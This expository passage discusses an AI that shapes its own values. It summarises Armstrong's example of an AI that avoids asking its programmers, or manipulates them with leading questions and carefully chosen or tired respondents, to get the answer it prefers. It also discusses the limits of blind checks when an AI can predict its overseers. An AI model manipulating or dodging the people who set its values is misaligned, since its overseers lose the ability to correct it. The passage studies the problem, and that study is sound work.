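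The AI could also influence the choice of its own values. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) gives a deliberately silly example of an AI that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and thinks the two are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first.

If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5 because there is an even chance that deaths are what count. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths. A badly designed AI scores these futures by its present, undecided values, at 0.5 and 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

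The obvious fix is to have the AI score each future by the values it would hold by then. The cake then scores 1 and the deaths score 3, so asking is worth 2 on average, and the AI asks. But if it knows its programmers well enough to predict that they will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Staying ignorant is worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills three people. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would favor the answer "cake" and might scheme to get it.

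Armstrong suggests it could do this by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired or asking a leading question. It could also present whichever version of the trolley cases produced the answer it wanted.

Armstrong's remedy is a mathematical condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Asking can move the AI's confidence in cake from 50 percent to 0 or 100, but the average it expects must stay at 50 whatever it does. The same must hold given any fact, or the AI could still gain by avoiding some kinds of information. Armstrong knew of no general design for an AI that would meet this condition. He also described an AI that would neither resist nor encourage changes to its values, because it would be indifferent to them.

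An AI like this could predict the results even if the designers couldn't see them. The custodian in the laboratory runs four simple rules and can check the arithmetic by hand, but in a one-time extrapolation the AI would do the calculation and probably also write the preview. The custodian would then be relying on the system that most needs checking.

Finally, nobody could use the log to correct a mistake. In the revisable case, a project learns how often its blind checks miss a serious fault, because the fault turns up later. Even if it completes 20 rounds without missing one, the true chance of a miss could still be as high as 14 percent per round, since a project with that rate would have 20 clean rounds about one time in 20. That record might satisfy a company updating a chatbot, but it is much less reassuring before an irreversible decision. The rounds with chatbots also would not have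 tested an AI that can predict and influence the people who check it.
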